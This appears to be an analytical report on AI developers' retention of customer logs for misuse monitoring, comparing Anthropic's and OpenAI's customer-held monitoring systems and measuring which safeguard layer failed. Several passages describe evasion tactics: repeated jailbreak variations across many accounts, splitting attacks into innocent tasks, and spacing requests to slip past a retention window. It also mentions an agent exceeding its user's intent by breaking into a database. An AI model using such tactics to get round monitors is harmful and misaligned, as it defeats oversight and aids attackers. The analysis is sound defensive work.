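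The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but slight variations of one prompt aren't. If a classifier recognises the underlying request however it is spelled, the four-hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Still, repetition works in practice. "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" (2024) reports getting harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o on 89% of test requests, using up to 10,000 variations of each.

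Anthropic can stop much of this without storing any text, by closing accounts after five blocks. But an attacker with 80 accounts can make five attempts from each and reach the same 87%. Each account would show only a few blocks, as an honest security engineer's might. Anthropic could detect the attack because the 400 prompts are nearly identical, but only if it still has the prompts or something derived from them.

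Logs also help after a safeguard has failed. If the classifier misses an attempt to bypass it, nothing flags the attempt at the time. If a researcher reports the technique two weeks later, Anthropic can search its logs for other people who used it. Without logs, it can fix the classifier but can't identify those people. Anthropic also wants the data to reduce false positives, since it can't study wrongly blocked requests it has already discarded.

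Two cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 show what reviewing many requests together can reveal. In August it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November it described a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company, and had split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent individually. They targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few.

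These cases are good evidence that linking requests works, but weaker evidence for ending ZDR. Anthropic caught both groups a year earlier under its old rules, and it hasn't said that either used a ZDR account. Customers with ZDR are mostly established companies that have negotiated a contract, and few of them are likely to be planning an attack.

The better argument for retention is that such a company's login can be stolen. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. If a bank's key is normally used to process loan documents during office hours and is then used to examine network software at three in the morning, the change is suspicious even if every request is permissible.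 A thief would also prefer an account whose traffic is deleted immediately. Anthropic hasn't published how many such thefts it found, or how many involved ZDR accounts, so outsiders can't judge how large the problem was.

### Who may read the logs

By default, no one at Anthropic can read a retained conversation. Automated systems analyse the conversations, and a small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after it has been flagged. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data without the customer's permission, and said at launch that it would use the data only for safety.

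Eligible organisations can also see records of access to their data and supply their own encryption keys. A company that supplies its own key can revoke it to make the stored logs unreadable. But Anthropic's monitoring has to decrypt the data to analyse it, so the key doesn't hide the data from Anthropic while the monitoring runs. Google encrypts its abuse-monitoring logs without the customer's key, so customers can't make those logs unreadable by revoking a key.

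Anthropic loosened the wording of these promises within weeks. In June, it said employees could see conversations only if its systems had flagged them for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing, and that reviewers' tools prevented copying and downloading. By July, it had dropped the word "serious", described flagging as just one example of a reason for access, and removed the sentence about copying. The protections themselves may not have changed, but customers could no longer cite the published promise.

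The exception for keeping data longer also changed. The June version allowed it when data was "part of a safety investigation" or when the law required it. In the current help article, a flag from an automated system is enough, although the page that lists the Covered Models still refers to an investigation. Most flags are false, so harmless requests can be kept longer under the new wording. If a company sends 1,000,000 harmless requests a month and the systems wrongly flag 0.1% of them, about 1,000 a month could be stored for up to two years, with as many as 24,000 in storage at once. For Claude in Slack, the workplace chat service, the *Data retention policy* also allows Anthropic to keep the classifiers' scores for flagged prompts for up to seven years.

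It is also unclear whether 30 days is a minimum or a maximum. Anthropic's list of Covered Models calls it a minimum, while AWS and Google both promise to keep the data for "up to 30 days". The difference matters because monitoring could miss an attack if the data is deleted too soon, while a privacy lawyer needs a limit on how long it can be kept.

### Retention as a condition of verified access

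Anthropic blocks less for users with verified access, so it relies more on monitoring what they do. Only approved partners can use Mythos, and the retention rule applies to them too because Mythos is a Covered Model. On Google Cloud, the condition extends to Claude Opus 4.7 and later and Sonnet 5 and later, where Google logs all traffic, but only from customers using those models within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

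Other developers attach similar conditions. Google Cloud applies the same logging to several of OpenAI's models, including every version of GPT Astra. Google's own Gemini 4 Argon has a version that permits more cybersecurity work, and Google stores that version's prompts and responses inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review by default.

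Accepting more monitoring in return for fewer blocks is a reasonable exchange, but security testers' prompts are unusually sensitive. A firm that tests 50 companies in a month sends Anthropic descriptions of flaws that those companies haven't fixed yet. Anyone who stole the logs could use them to break into the firm's clients, perhaps without needing the model. Many companies also take more than 30 days to install a fix, so some of the flaws will still be open when Anthropic deletes the logs.

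### Objections from regulated firms

The day after the launch, Reuters cited a report in The Verge that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable while its lawyers examined the new retention rule. Microsoft was reportedly concerned about customer data and confidential information. It was also selling the model to its cloud customers.

The rule is particularly difficult for lawyers, who must keep clients' information confidential. Lutkus adds that the American Bar Association's competence rule, Model Rule 1.1, requires them to understand the risks of the technology they use. These duties don't rule out Fable, since American law firms already store client files with outside cloud companies, which bar rules generally allow if the lawyers take reasonable care. German criminal law punishes doctors and lawyers who reveal clients' secrets, but makes an exception for sharing them with service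 providers they need and have bound to secrecy. Such exceptions are harder to apply to a reviewer at an AI company who opens a privileged memo than to a server that stores it.

According to Anthropic, many customers wanted their own staff to do the reviewing, because their industries have rules about who may see legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports of drug side effects.

The legal obstacle for American health data is smaller than some critics suggested. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, requires a contract and safeguards such as access controls, but it doesn't require a contractor to delete records immediately. Anthropic tells healthcare customers that they don't need ZDR if they have its HIPAA arrangement, which allows Covered Models in some configurations. But the arrangement doesn't cover Claude Code, and a hospital that uses Bedrock has to rely on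 Amazon's terms instead.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies when prompts contain personal data, such as a borrower's name or a patient's symptoms. Its data minimisation principle allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Its storage limitation principle allows the company to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, but does not set a number of days.

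*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated the GDPR and other privacy rules. This is too sweeping, because trade secrets aren't personal data as such, and the GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Health data need a further legal ground. Keeping logs for thirty days can be lawful, but someone has to show that a smaller or shorter record wouldn't be enough.

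Data minimisation is the harder test to meet, because the rule covers all traffic on these models. A bank could fairly ask why Anthropic needs to keep the bank's meeting notes to catch hackers. Anthropic would answer that a careful attacker makes each request look ordinary, so no one can know in advance which ones to keep. That is a persuasive reason to store a broad range of requests, but a less persuasive reason to store them in full, since a developer could find near-identical prompts by comparing short fragments with the identifying details removed. Google makes such fragments for its own frontier models, although it may store the full text as well.

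The GDPR also distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. Anthropic's terms describe it as processing Covered Model data "on Customer's behalf", which would make it a processor. But Anthropic chose the purpose and length of retention, and a customer who disagrees can only avoid the model. A regulator might therefore conclude that Anthropic is a controller for this monitoring and is responsible for justifying it. AWS seems to have anticipated this problem, as its documentation states that customers who choose the review setting are "explicitly instructing" AWS to keep their data.

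### What a court can do with stored chats

A company can keep a promise to delete data after 30 days only while the law allows deletion. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought related cases. The publishers feared that OpenAI was losing evidence, such as chats in which people used ChatGPT to read articles without paying. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had normally removed chats within 30 days after users deleted them, but it now had to keep them, even when the users had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

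The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API traffic. It did not affect API customers with ZDR, because OpenAI had no logs to preserve for them. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, after 136 days. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

A similar order against Anthropic could greatly increase the number of stored Fable conversations. Under the 30-day rule, a law firm that sends 10,000 requests a day has about 300,000 in storage at any time. If a court forbade deletion for 136 days, that total would grow to about 1.66 million, even if the firm had no part in the case. The court wouldn't necessarily give anyone access to the conversations, and it could order names removed first. But removing names may not protect a client whose merger or illness is recognisable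 from the facts.

This risk is a strong reason for a law firm to want zero data retention, and the log of reviewers' access does not reduce it. Anthropic lists legal duties as an exception to deletion, so customers were told about the risk, but they could not remove it by changing their settings.

### Why 30 days?

When Anthropic defended the rule in September, it said that detection required storing data for "a meaningful period of time". That is a reason to retain data for some time, but it doesn't explain why the period should be 30 days instead of seven or 90.

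The right retention period depends on how slowly attackers work. An attacker who sends 400 variations of a prompt in an afternoon would be visible in a one-day log. But if an attacker asks 20 questions about a weapons project, one every five days, a 30-day log never contains more than six of them, while a 90-day log can contain 18. If the monitoring needs eight related questions to raise an alarm, it will miss the project with a 30-day log. An attacker who has read Anthropic's policy knows the retention period and can space out questions accordingly.

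Investigators also need time to examine the retained data. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation after first detecting it. Thirty days is long enough for an investigation of that length, but a single case is weak evidence that it is long enough for others.

Anthropic may have chosen 30 days for convenience, since that was already its standard setting for business customers without ZDR. Google uses the same limit for frontier models, though it may keep other flagged prompts for up to 90 days. Forrester noted that the period matches one in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility were now closely related. The order concerns access to models before release, not customers' conversations, so the matching number is weak evidence of a connection.

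Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing, for each operation it has detected, the age of the oldest request it needed to recognise the pattern. If a seven-day log would have revealed 95% of them, keeping everyone's data for another 23 days would be hard to justify under the GDPR. If many needed the full 30 days, the period might be too short. These figures would be biased towards whatever period Anthropic already uses, because a company that deletes its logs after 30 days will rarely discover an operation that takes 60. Anthropic could correct for this by keeping a small sample of consenting customers' logs for longer and checking what the 30-day monitoring missed.

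Since September, Anthropic has temporarily let some eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention (ZDR) while it introduces a system in which customers store the logs themselves.

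## Monitoring when the customer holds the logs

Many companies accepted that someone should look for attacks spread over many requests, but they didn't want the developer to keep their prompts for that purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system in which the customer keeps the logs and software searches them. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19, 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1.

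OpenAI's preview came a week after Anthropic defended 30-day retention in a risk report as "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Anthropic also expected the rule to hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Wall Street Journal report that described the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. Reuters reported the next day that Anthropic planned to let companies keep the logs in their own cloud accounts.

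### How OpenAI's system works

OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters an example of what the system should catch. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then, in a later conversation, asks about remote access and what security tools can detect. Under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI's safety systems evaluate each interaction separately and keep nothing that could connect the two.

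With PSP, both conversations go into storage that the customer controls, and automated systems examine them together. If they find a likely attack, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's staff can't open the conversations even after a flag.

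The customer investigates with its own records and can share the relevant conversations with OpenAI if it wants to appeal. Sharing them may be difficult for an honest customer. If a law firm's flagged conversation contains a client's secrets, OpenAI can't see that the work was legitimate, and the firm may not be free to share the conversation.

OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Its developer documentation now lists Private Retention with PSP, under which OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and rules out human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI can impose this arrangement by giving a customer written notice that a model is no longer eligible for ZDR, so its promise to keep offering ZDR on frontier models is conditional. The documentation doesn't specify who holds the keys.

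OpenAI says that, for some requests under Private Retention, it may keep flagged content and a sample of the traffic. Sampling is better for privacy than keeping everything, but it makes patterns harder to find. If OpenAI kept a random 10% of unflagged requests and needed eight of an attacker's 20 innocent-looking questions to recognise a plan, it would have enough of them in only about one in 2,400 such attacks. The real sampling rate may be much higher.

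PSP is for eligible business and API customers, not for people with consumer ChatGPT plans. Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web cites. OpenAI began the wider rollout on September 22, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month, and its documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper.

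### How Anthropic's system works

With EFS, Claude's inputs and outputs go into the customer's own cloud storage. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of the most recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities, and for signs of stolen logins.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the report from its storage or through an API, and feed it into the software it already uses to gather security warnings (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). To see what happened, the team presumably has to look up the conversations in its own logs.

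The system can also detect when an AI agent goes beyond what its user intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The customer has at least as much reason as Anthropic to want an alert when this happens.

In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A company that enabled only customer-owned storage would have moved its logs, but Anthropic's staff might still be able to review them, so its lawyers should check all three options.

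*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that EFS entered public beta in late November. It works on Anthropic's own developer platform, including the version on AWS, and on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Pogorelec doesn't list Claude Code or the Claude Enterprise app among the supported products, although Anthropic had promised support for both. To get access, companies fill in a form so that Anthropic can confirm their eligibility, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*.

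### The two systems compared

| | OpenAI's PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's | The customer's cloud storage, at Amazon or Google in the beta |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, in the design OpenAI previewed | The customer, if it chooses that option |
| What reads the content | Automated safety systems | Automated safety systems, which the cloud provider runs on Bedrock and Google Cloud |
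| Who sees an alert | The customer sees all of it, and OpenAI sees the category and severity | The customer; Anthropic mentions no signal to itself |
| Who investigates | The customer, which may share evidence with OpenAI | The customer |
| Who can suspend an account | OpenAI, based on the signal | Anthropic, under its usage policy, but it hasn't said whether an ignored alert would lead to suspension |
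| Who pays | OpenAI gives no price; the customer presumably pays for its own storage | The customer pays its cloud provider, and Anthropic charges nothing |
| What is exempt | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Anthropic mentions no exemption |

US law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even under ZDR. This is an exception to its promise that staff never see customer content. For example, if the classifier wrongly flagged a hospital's photograph of a child's rash, a reviewer at OpenAI could see it.

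Storing the logs should cost little. If a firm has 300,000 requests in its window and each contains about 80 kilobytes of text, it must store 24 gigabytes, which would cost 72 cents a month at a hypothetical monthly price of three cents per gigabyte. Agents that reread long files could produce a thousand times as much text, and storing it would still cost under $1,000 a month, though providers also charge for reading, writing and moving the data. Most companies will probably spend far more on the staff who investigate alerts.

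Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly argued in August that zero retention moves the work of gathering evidence to the customer but doesn't remove it (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). He saw the dispute as being about who holds that evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI was willing to hold only the alert and leave the rest with the customer.

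The design Anthropic announced in September largely removed that difference. Based on the companies' own descriptions, OpenAI may now learn more from an alert than Anthropic does, because OpenAI always receives the category and severity.

### Zero retention in the meantime

EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was. Anthropic later added Fable 5.2. The offer covers a company's internal business applications, so it generally leaves out services that the public can prompt. The makers of certain products built on Claude may extend it to their own business customers. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on this traffic and can withdraw the offer, including for misuse.

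In the 84 days between announcing the offer and the report of the beta on November 24, Anthropic couldn't search these customers' past traffic for patterns, although it had called such searches essential in August. It could reply that these companies are unlikely to be planning attacks, but that was also a reason not to take ZDR away from them in June. Anthropic can withdraw the offer if someone misuses it, for example with a stolen login, but only if it notices.

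The change from ZDR to EFS could provide evidence about how useful stored logs are. If, in the first months of monitoring, customers confirm many thefts that the real-time classifiers missed, Anthropic's original argument will look much stronger.

### A log that didn't exist before

Anthropic says EFS gives customers the same "complete privacy" as ZDR. That may be nearly true of privacy from Anthropic, which keeps no copy once the data reaches the customer's storage. But EFS requires a stored copy, whereas under ZDR a company could use Claude without anyone storing the conversation. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this distinction between where a mandatory copy is kept and whether one has to exist.

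Who holds the logs matters in a lawsuit. If a publisher sued Anthropic and a court told the company to preserve its logs, it would have few conversations from EFS customers to preserve. If someone sued an EFS customer, the other side could ask for the customer's logs, including a month of its employees' prompts. As a party to the case, the customer could at least object, whereas OpenAI's users had little say when a court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting their chats in 2025.

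How long the customer must keep the logs is less clear. The Stack reported in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. If a company could delete everything after three days, the software couldn't connect a question asked on Monday with one asked the following week, so Anthropic presumably requires a minimum period.

### What the software has to read

Neither system hides the content from software, because the monitor needs the decrypted text whoever holds the key.

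OpenAI argues that its staff can't read content in its storage because they have no copy of the customer's keys. This is convincing only if they also can't change the software that uses the keys. Otherwise, an engineer could alter the monitor to copy every prompt into a file.

Confidential computing and remote attestation can prevent this. Confidential computing keeps a program's memory encrypted while it runs, so even the machine's operators can't read it. With remote attestation, the processor calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and signs it with a key built into the chip. The customer's key server compares the hash with that of an approved version and releases the decryption key only if they match. If an engineer added a line that copied prompts, the hash would change and the server would withhold the key.

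A hash identifies the program but doesn't show whether it is trustworthy. A developer also has good reason to keep its detection rules secret from attackers, so customers might have to rely on an outside auditor to inspect them. Every update changes the hash and needs a new approval, and a customer that approves updates slowly may still be running an old monitor when a new kind of attack arrives. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates among the challenges, along with appeals, incidents and the question of which parts of the system to trust. Neither company mentioned confidential computing or attestation when it announced its system.

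OpenAI's narrow signal provides some protection even if the monitor is faulty. If there are 10 categories and four levels of severity, an alert can take 40 forms and carries at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits of information. A page of text contains several thousand bits, so a corrupted monitor would need roughly a thousand alerts to leak one page. An accurate alert can still reveal something sensitive. For example, a severe biology alert from a drug company might hint at what the company is working on.

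### When the customer ignores an alert

A company's own security team is often the best judge of an alert. It can ask an employee whether she was the one examining network software at 3 a.m., and it knows whether the company owns the server she examined. It also has a strong interest in stopping a thief or a rogue agent. But Safety Cases may go unread if a firm is too small to have anyone to review them or so large that it receives too many.

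The arrangement works badly when the people who receive the alerts are responsible for the misuse. If a criminal group got access through a front company, it would learn from each alert which activity the monitor had flagged, and it could try again more carefully. Eligibility checks should keep out most such groups, but they won't stop a dishonest manager at a real company.

OpenAI's design partly answers this objection, because OpenAI can suspend an account even if the customer does nothing. But it has to decide with very little information. When it gets a severe cyber alert, OpenAI can't tell from the category and severity whether an insider is attacking a hospital or the hospital is running an authorised penetration test.

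OpenAI's Safety Retention rule lets it make a model ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for a particular customer, store the content its classifiers flag and have staff review it. OpenAI can do this when it considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It has to notify the customer in advance, which gives a customer who is misusing the model time to stop or move to another provider.

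Anthropic's announcement leaves the problem largely open. Flags go to the customer, whose staff "take it from there". Anthropic doesn't give a deadline for responding or say what happens if nobody responds. Its real-time classifiers still block individual requests, but some attacks get past them, which is why EFS exists.

Anthropic could require customers to close each severe case within a week by choosing from a few outcomes, such as a false alarm, a stolen login or deliberate misuse, and suspend customers that don't answer. This would keep honest customers from forgetting a case, though it wouldn't stop dishonest ones from lying. Anthropic could also learn from the answers how often the monitor is wrong. It needs feedback like this because it doesn't train its classifiers on EFS data, so it can't use that data to learn from requests it wrongly blocked, which was one of the benefits it had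 claimed for retention.

### An attack spread over several customers

Suppose a thief has stolen logins from four companies and needs answers to 20 related questions, so he asks five through each. If the monitor can detect the plan only when it sees at least eight related questions, it will miss the plan in any one company's logs. A developer that held all four sets of logs could notice that the 20 questions concerned the same target.

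Attackers already divide their work in similar ways. Pogorelec describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. In it, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Dividing the tasks between stolen accounts as well would be a small step.

OpenAI lists coordination across accounts as a risk that PSP should address, and Anthropic says that effective detection requires comparing traffic "across time and accounts". Both systems could plausibly compare traffic across accounts within one company, but neither announcement explains how they would connect accounts at different companies.

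OpenAI's signals would help only a little. If 10,000 customers each had an independent 2% chance of a false mild cyber alert in a given month, OpenAI would expect 200 false alerts, and the number would typically vary by about 14 from month to month. Even if the five questions at each company triggered a mild alert, the four extra alerts wouldn't stand out, and OpenAI wouldn't have the content it would need to link them.

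The monitor could instead turn distinctive details, such as the address of the target's server, into short codes and send the developer only those. Matching codes from four companies would reveal the connection. But anyone who knew how to compute the codes could also test guesses, such as whether a law firm had been discussing a particular company.

A less intrusive method would rely on a customer that discovers an attack choosing to share the details. The developer could then update its monitor to recognise the technique and use it to search every other customer's rolling window of logs, without its staff reading the conversations. This would recover some of what the developer lost when it gave up central logs, but only if the first victim notices the attack while the other customers' logs still exist. For customers on Bedrock and Google Cloud, Anthropic would also need Amazon and Google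 to run the search, because they operate the safeguards there.

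## Which safeguard failed: measuring one layer's share of the outcome

When an attacker gets a harmful answer from a hosted model, the prompt filter, the model's refusal training and the exchange classifier have usually all failed. But a wrongful refusal can come from a single layer while the others work correctly.

Under the common "but-for" test of causation, which courts also use, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the prompt filter had blocked the attacker's request, he would have got nothing, so the filter's miss is a but-for cause of the harm. The same is true of the model's failure to refuse and the exchange classifier's miss, so the test correctly identifies all three failures as causes but doesn't single one out.

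The but-for test has the opposite problem with refusals. Suppose Fable's broad biology classifier and one of its narrower weapons classifiers both flag a student's question about brewing yeast. If either had let the question through, the other would still have blocked it. Under the test, neither classifier caused the refusal, even though together they were its only cause.

### Degree of responsibility

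Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, handle such cases by asking how much else would have to change before the outcome depended on one thing alone. If that takes at least k other changes, the thing's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1).

They illustrate this with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before a single vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. The same calculation for safeguards gives:

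| Outcome | Other layers that would have to change (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, after three layers missed it | 0 | 1 for each layer |
| Wrongful refusal, one layer fired | 0 | 1 for that layer, 0 for the others |
| Wrongful refusal, two layers fired | 1 | 1/2 for each layer that fired |
| Wrongful refusal, three layers fired | 2 | 1/3 for each layer that fired |

These degrees needn't add up to 1, as shares would. In the case of the harmful answer, they add up to 3, because a correct decision by any one layer would have prevented it. The student gets her answer only if the developer corrects both classifiers. A developer that corrects only the broad classifier will see no improvement, and may wrongly conclude that the broad classifier had nothing to do with the refusal.

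The pattern reverses in a cascade such as OpenAI's biology check, which blocks a request only if both stages flag it. If the check blocks the yeast question, the topic classifier and the reasoning model each have a degree of responsibility of 1. Responsibility in this sense doesn't imply error, since the topic classifier was right that the question was about biology.

The formula also ignores how reliable a layer normally is. When an attack gets past every layer, a classifier that usually catches 99% of attacks has the same degree of responsibility as one that usually catches 30%. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that considers what is normal or typical. An investigator using it could reasonably look at the stronger classifier first, because its miss is more surprising and more likely to mean that something has broken.

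### When an earlier layer blocks first

Many safeguards act in sequence. If the prompt filter blocks a question, the model never answers it, so the exchange classifier has no answer to check, even if it would have blocked the answer too.

Chockler and Halpern discuss a case with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, but only Suzy's throw counts as a cause. Her degree of responsibility depends on which alternatives we consider. It is 1 if we allow a scenario in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still misses, and 1/2 if we reject that scenario as unreasonable because Billy never misses.

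For a wrongful refusal, 1/2 is the more useful answer. If the exchange classifier is known to block such questions, it is unrealistic to suppose that it would have allowed this one, and correcting the filter alone wouldn't help the student. But the exchange classifier gets a degree of 0 because it never ran. A developer that counts only live blocks would find no evidence that this classifier wrongly blocks such questions until after correcting the filter.

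Often nobody knows what the later layer would have done. If the exchange classifier blocks 40% of similar questions, the filter's expected degree of responsibility is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8.

Chockler and Halpern define blame as an expectation of this kind, normally calculated from what someone knew, or should have known, before acting. A developer whose tests had shown that a filter blocked yeast questions would therefore bear more blame for the refusal than one with no reason to expect it.

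### Dividing the credit over many attacks

A developer that has to decide which safeguards to keep needs averages more than verdicts on single cases. Suppose the prompt filter misses 20% of attacks, the exchange classifier 5% and refusal training 30%, and that their errors are independent. The share of attacks that gets through is

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.003,

or 0.3%. The three layers together stop 99.7%.

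One way to credit a layer is to remove it and see how many more attacks succeed. Without the filter, 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% of attacks would get through instead of 0.3%, so the filter's credit is 1.2 percentage points. Without the exchange classifier, 6% would get through, for a credit of 5.7 points. Without refusal training, 1% would, for a credit of 0.7 points. These credits add up to only 7.6 of the 99.7 points that the three layers block together, because at least two layers would stop most attacks, and those attacks would still fail if one layer were removed.

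The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the full 99.7 points. It imagines adding the layers one at a time, counts how many further attacks each one stops when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. With three layers there are six orders. Out of every 100 attacks, the filter stops:

- 80 if it comes first, which happens in two orders
- 4 if only the exchange classifier came before it, since 5 attacks remain
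- 24 if only refusal training came before it, since 30 remain
- 1.2 if it comes last, which also happens in two orders, since 1.5 remain.

Its Shapley value is therefore

(80 + 80 + 4 + 24 + 1.2 + 1.2) / 6 ≈ 31.7.

The same procedure gives the exchange classifier (95 + 95 + 19 + 28.5 + 5.7 + 5.7) / 6 ≈ 41.5, and refusal training (70 + 70 + 14 + 3.5 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 6 ≈ 26.5.

A developer's ordinary records would show different shares. The filter receives all 100 attacks and stops 80. Refusal training stops 14 of the remaining 20, and the exchange classifier stops 5.7 of the last 6.

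| Layer | Attacks missed alone | Credit by removal | Shapley value | Blocks recorded live, per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 20% | 1.2 | 31.7 | 80 |
| Refusal training | 30% | 0.7 | 26.5 | 14 |
| Exchange classifier | 5% | 5.7 | 41.5 | 5.7 |
| Total | | 7.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The exchange classifier is the most accurate layer, but it records the fewest blocks because it comes last. The live count shows how many blocks each layer happened to make, which is a poor measure of the layer's value. Credit by removal measures what would change if the developer switched off one layer and left the rest alone. The Shapley value is a way to divide the credit for all the stopped attacks fairly when no order of the layers deserves priority.

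Neither one shows which layer to improve. Because the miss rates multiply, halving any one of them halves the number of successful attacks. Cutting refusal training's misses from 30% to 15% has the same effect as cutting the exchange classifier's from 5% to 2.5%, so the developer should choose whichever is cheaper.

### Duplicates and combinations

Measuring a layer's contribution by removing it can be badly misleading when layers overlap. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every component has an identical copy. Removing any one component changes nothing, so each gets no credit. A developer that ran two copies of the exchange classifier and trusted this result might remove both, and successful attacks would rise from 0.3% to 6%.

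Something similar could have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio found that the model's refusal training was weak, which its production safeguards had hidden. Measuring refusal training's contribution in that test by removing it would have shown no effect, whether it worked perfectly or barely at all.

The Shapley value gives identical copies of a safeguard equal credit, but their combined credit can exceed what the safeguard would get alone. In the example above, the single exchange classifier got 41.5 points. With two copies, each would get 28.2, or 56.4 together, even though the second copy stops no additional attacks. A team could therefore increase its apparent contribution by splitting one safeguard into two.

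A developer that runs every layer on every test attack can calculate Shapley values without assuming that the layers' errors are independent. If only one layer would stop an attack, that layer gets one point. If two would stop it, each gets half a point, and so on. A layer's Shapley value is its average score over all attacks. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) calculates exact values this way for 18 AI models on 880 problems, counting a problem as solved if any one model solves it. A layer's score on a blocked attack is also its degree of responsibility for the block, so Shapley value and degree of responsibility agree on average for blocked attacks.

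Two measures of responsibility can disagree about a single refusal. Suppose a probe and a language model form a cascade that blocks a request only if both flag it, while a separate exchange classifier can block it alone. All three flag a harmless question. To reverse the refusal, the developer would have to change the exchange classifier's decision and either of the other two. Each of the three has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which doesn't reflect that the exchange classifier's decision has to change in every case. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism with an example of the same form, and proposes a Shapley-based value instead. In this example, that value is 2/3 for the exchange classifier and 1/6 each for the probe and the language model, which is a better guide to where to start making changes.

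### When layers miss the same attacks

The 0.3% figure assumed that errors were independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layered defences but "nobody says what a layer is worth", and notes that the multiplication has to be corrected where errors are not independent.

For two layers the correction is exact. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

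p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The second term is the covariance, which measures how much more often the misses coincide than they would by chance. Take two layers that each miss 10%. If ρ is 0, both miss 1% of attacks. If ρ is 0.6, the share is

0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064,

or 6.4%. The second layer then reduces successful attacks from 10% to 6.4%, which is still an improvement but much less than a developer would expect from multiplying.

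Layers can be this strongly correlated without sharing any flaw. Suppose 8% of attacks are hard, and each layer misses 90% of the hard ones and 3% of the rest. Even if the layers err independently on any given attack, each misses about 10% of all attacks, and about 6.6% of attacks get past both. Two classifiers from different companies, trained on different data, could show the same pattern simply because some attacks are hard for any classifier to catch.

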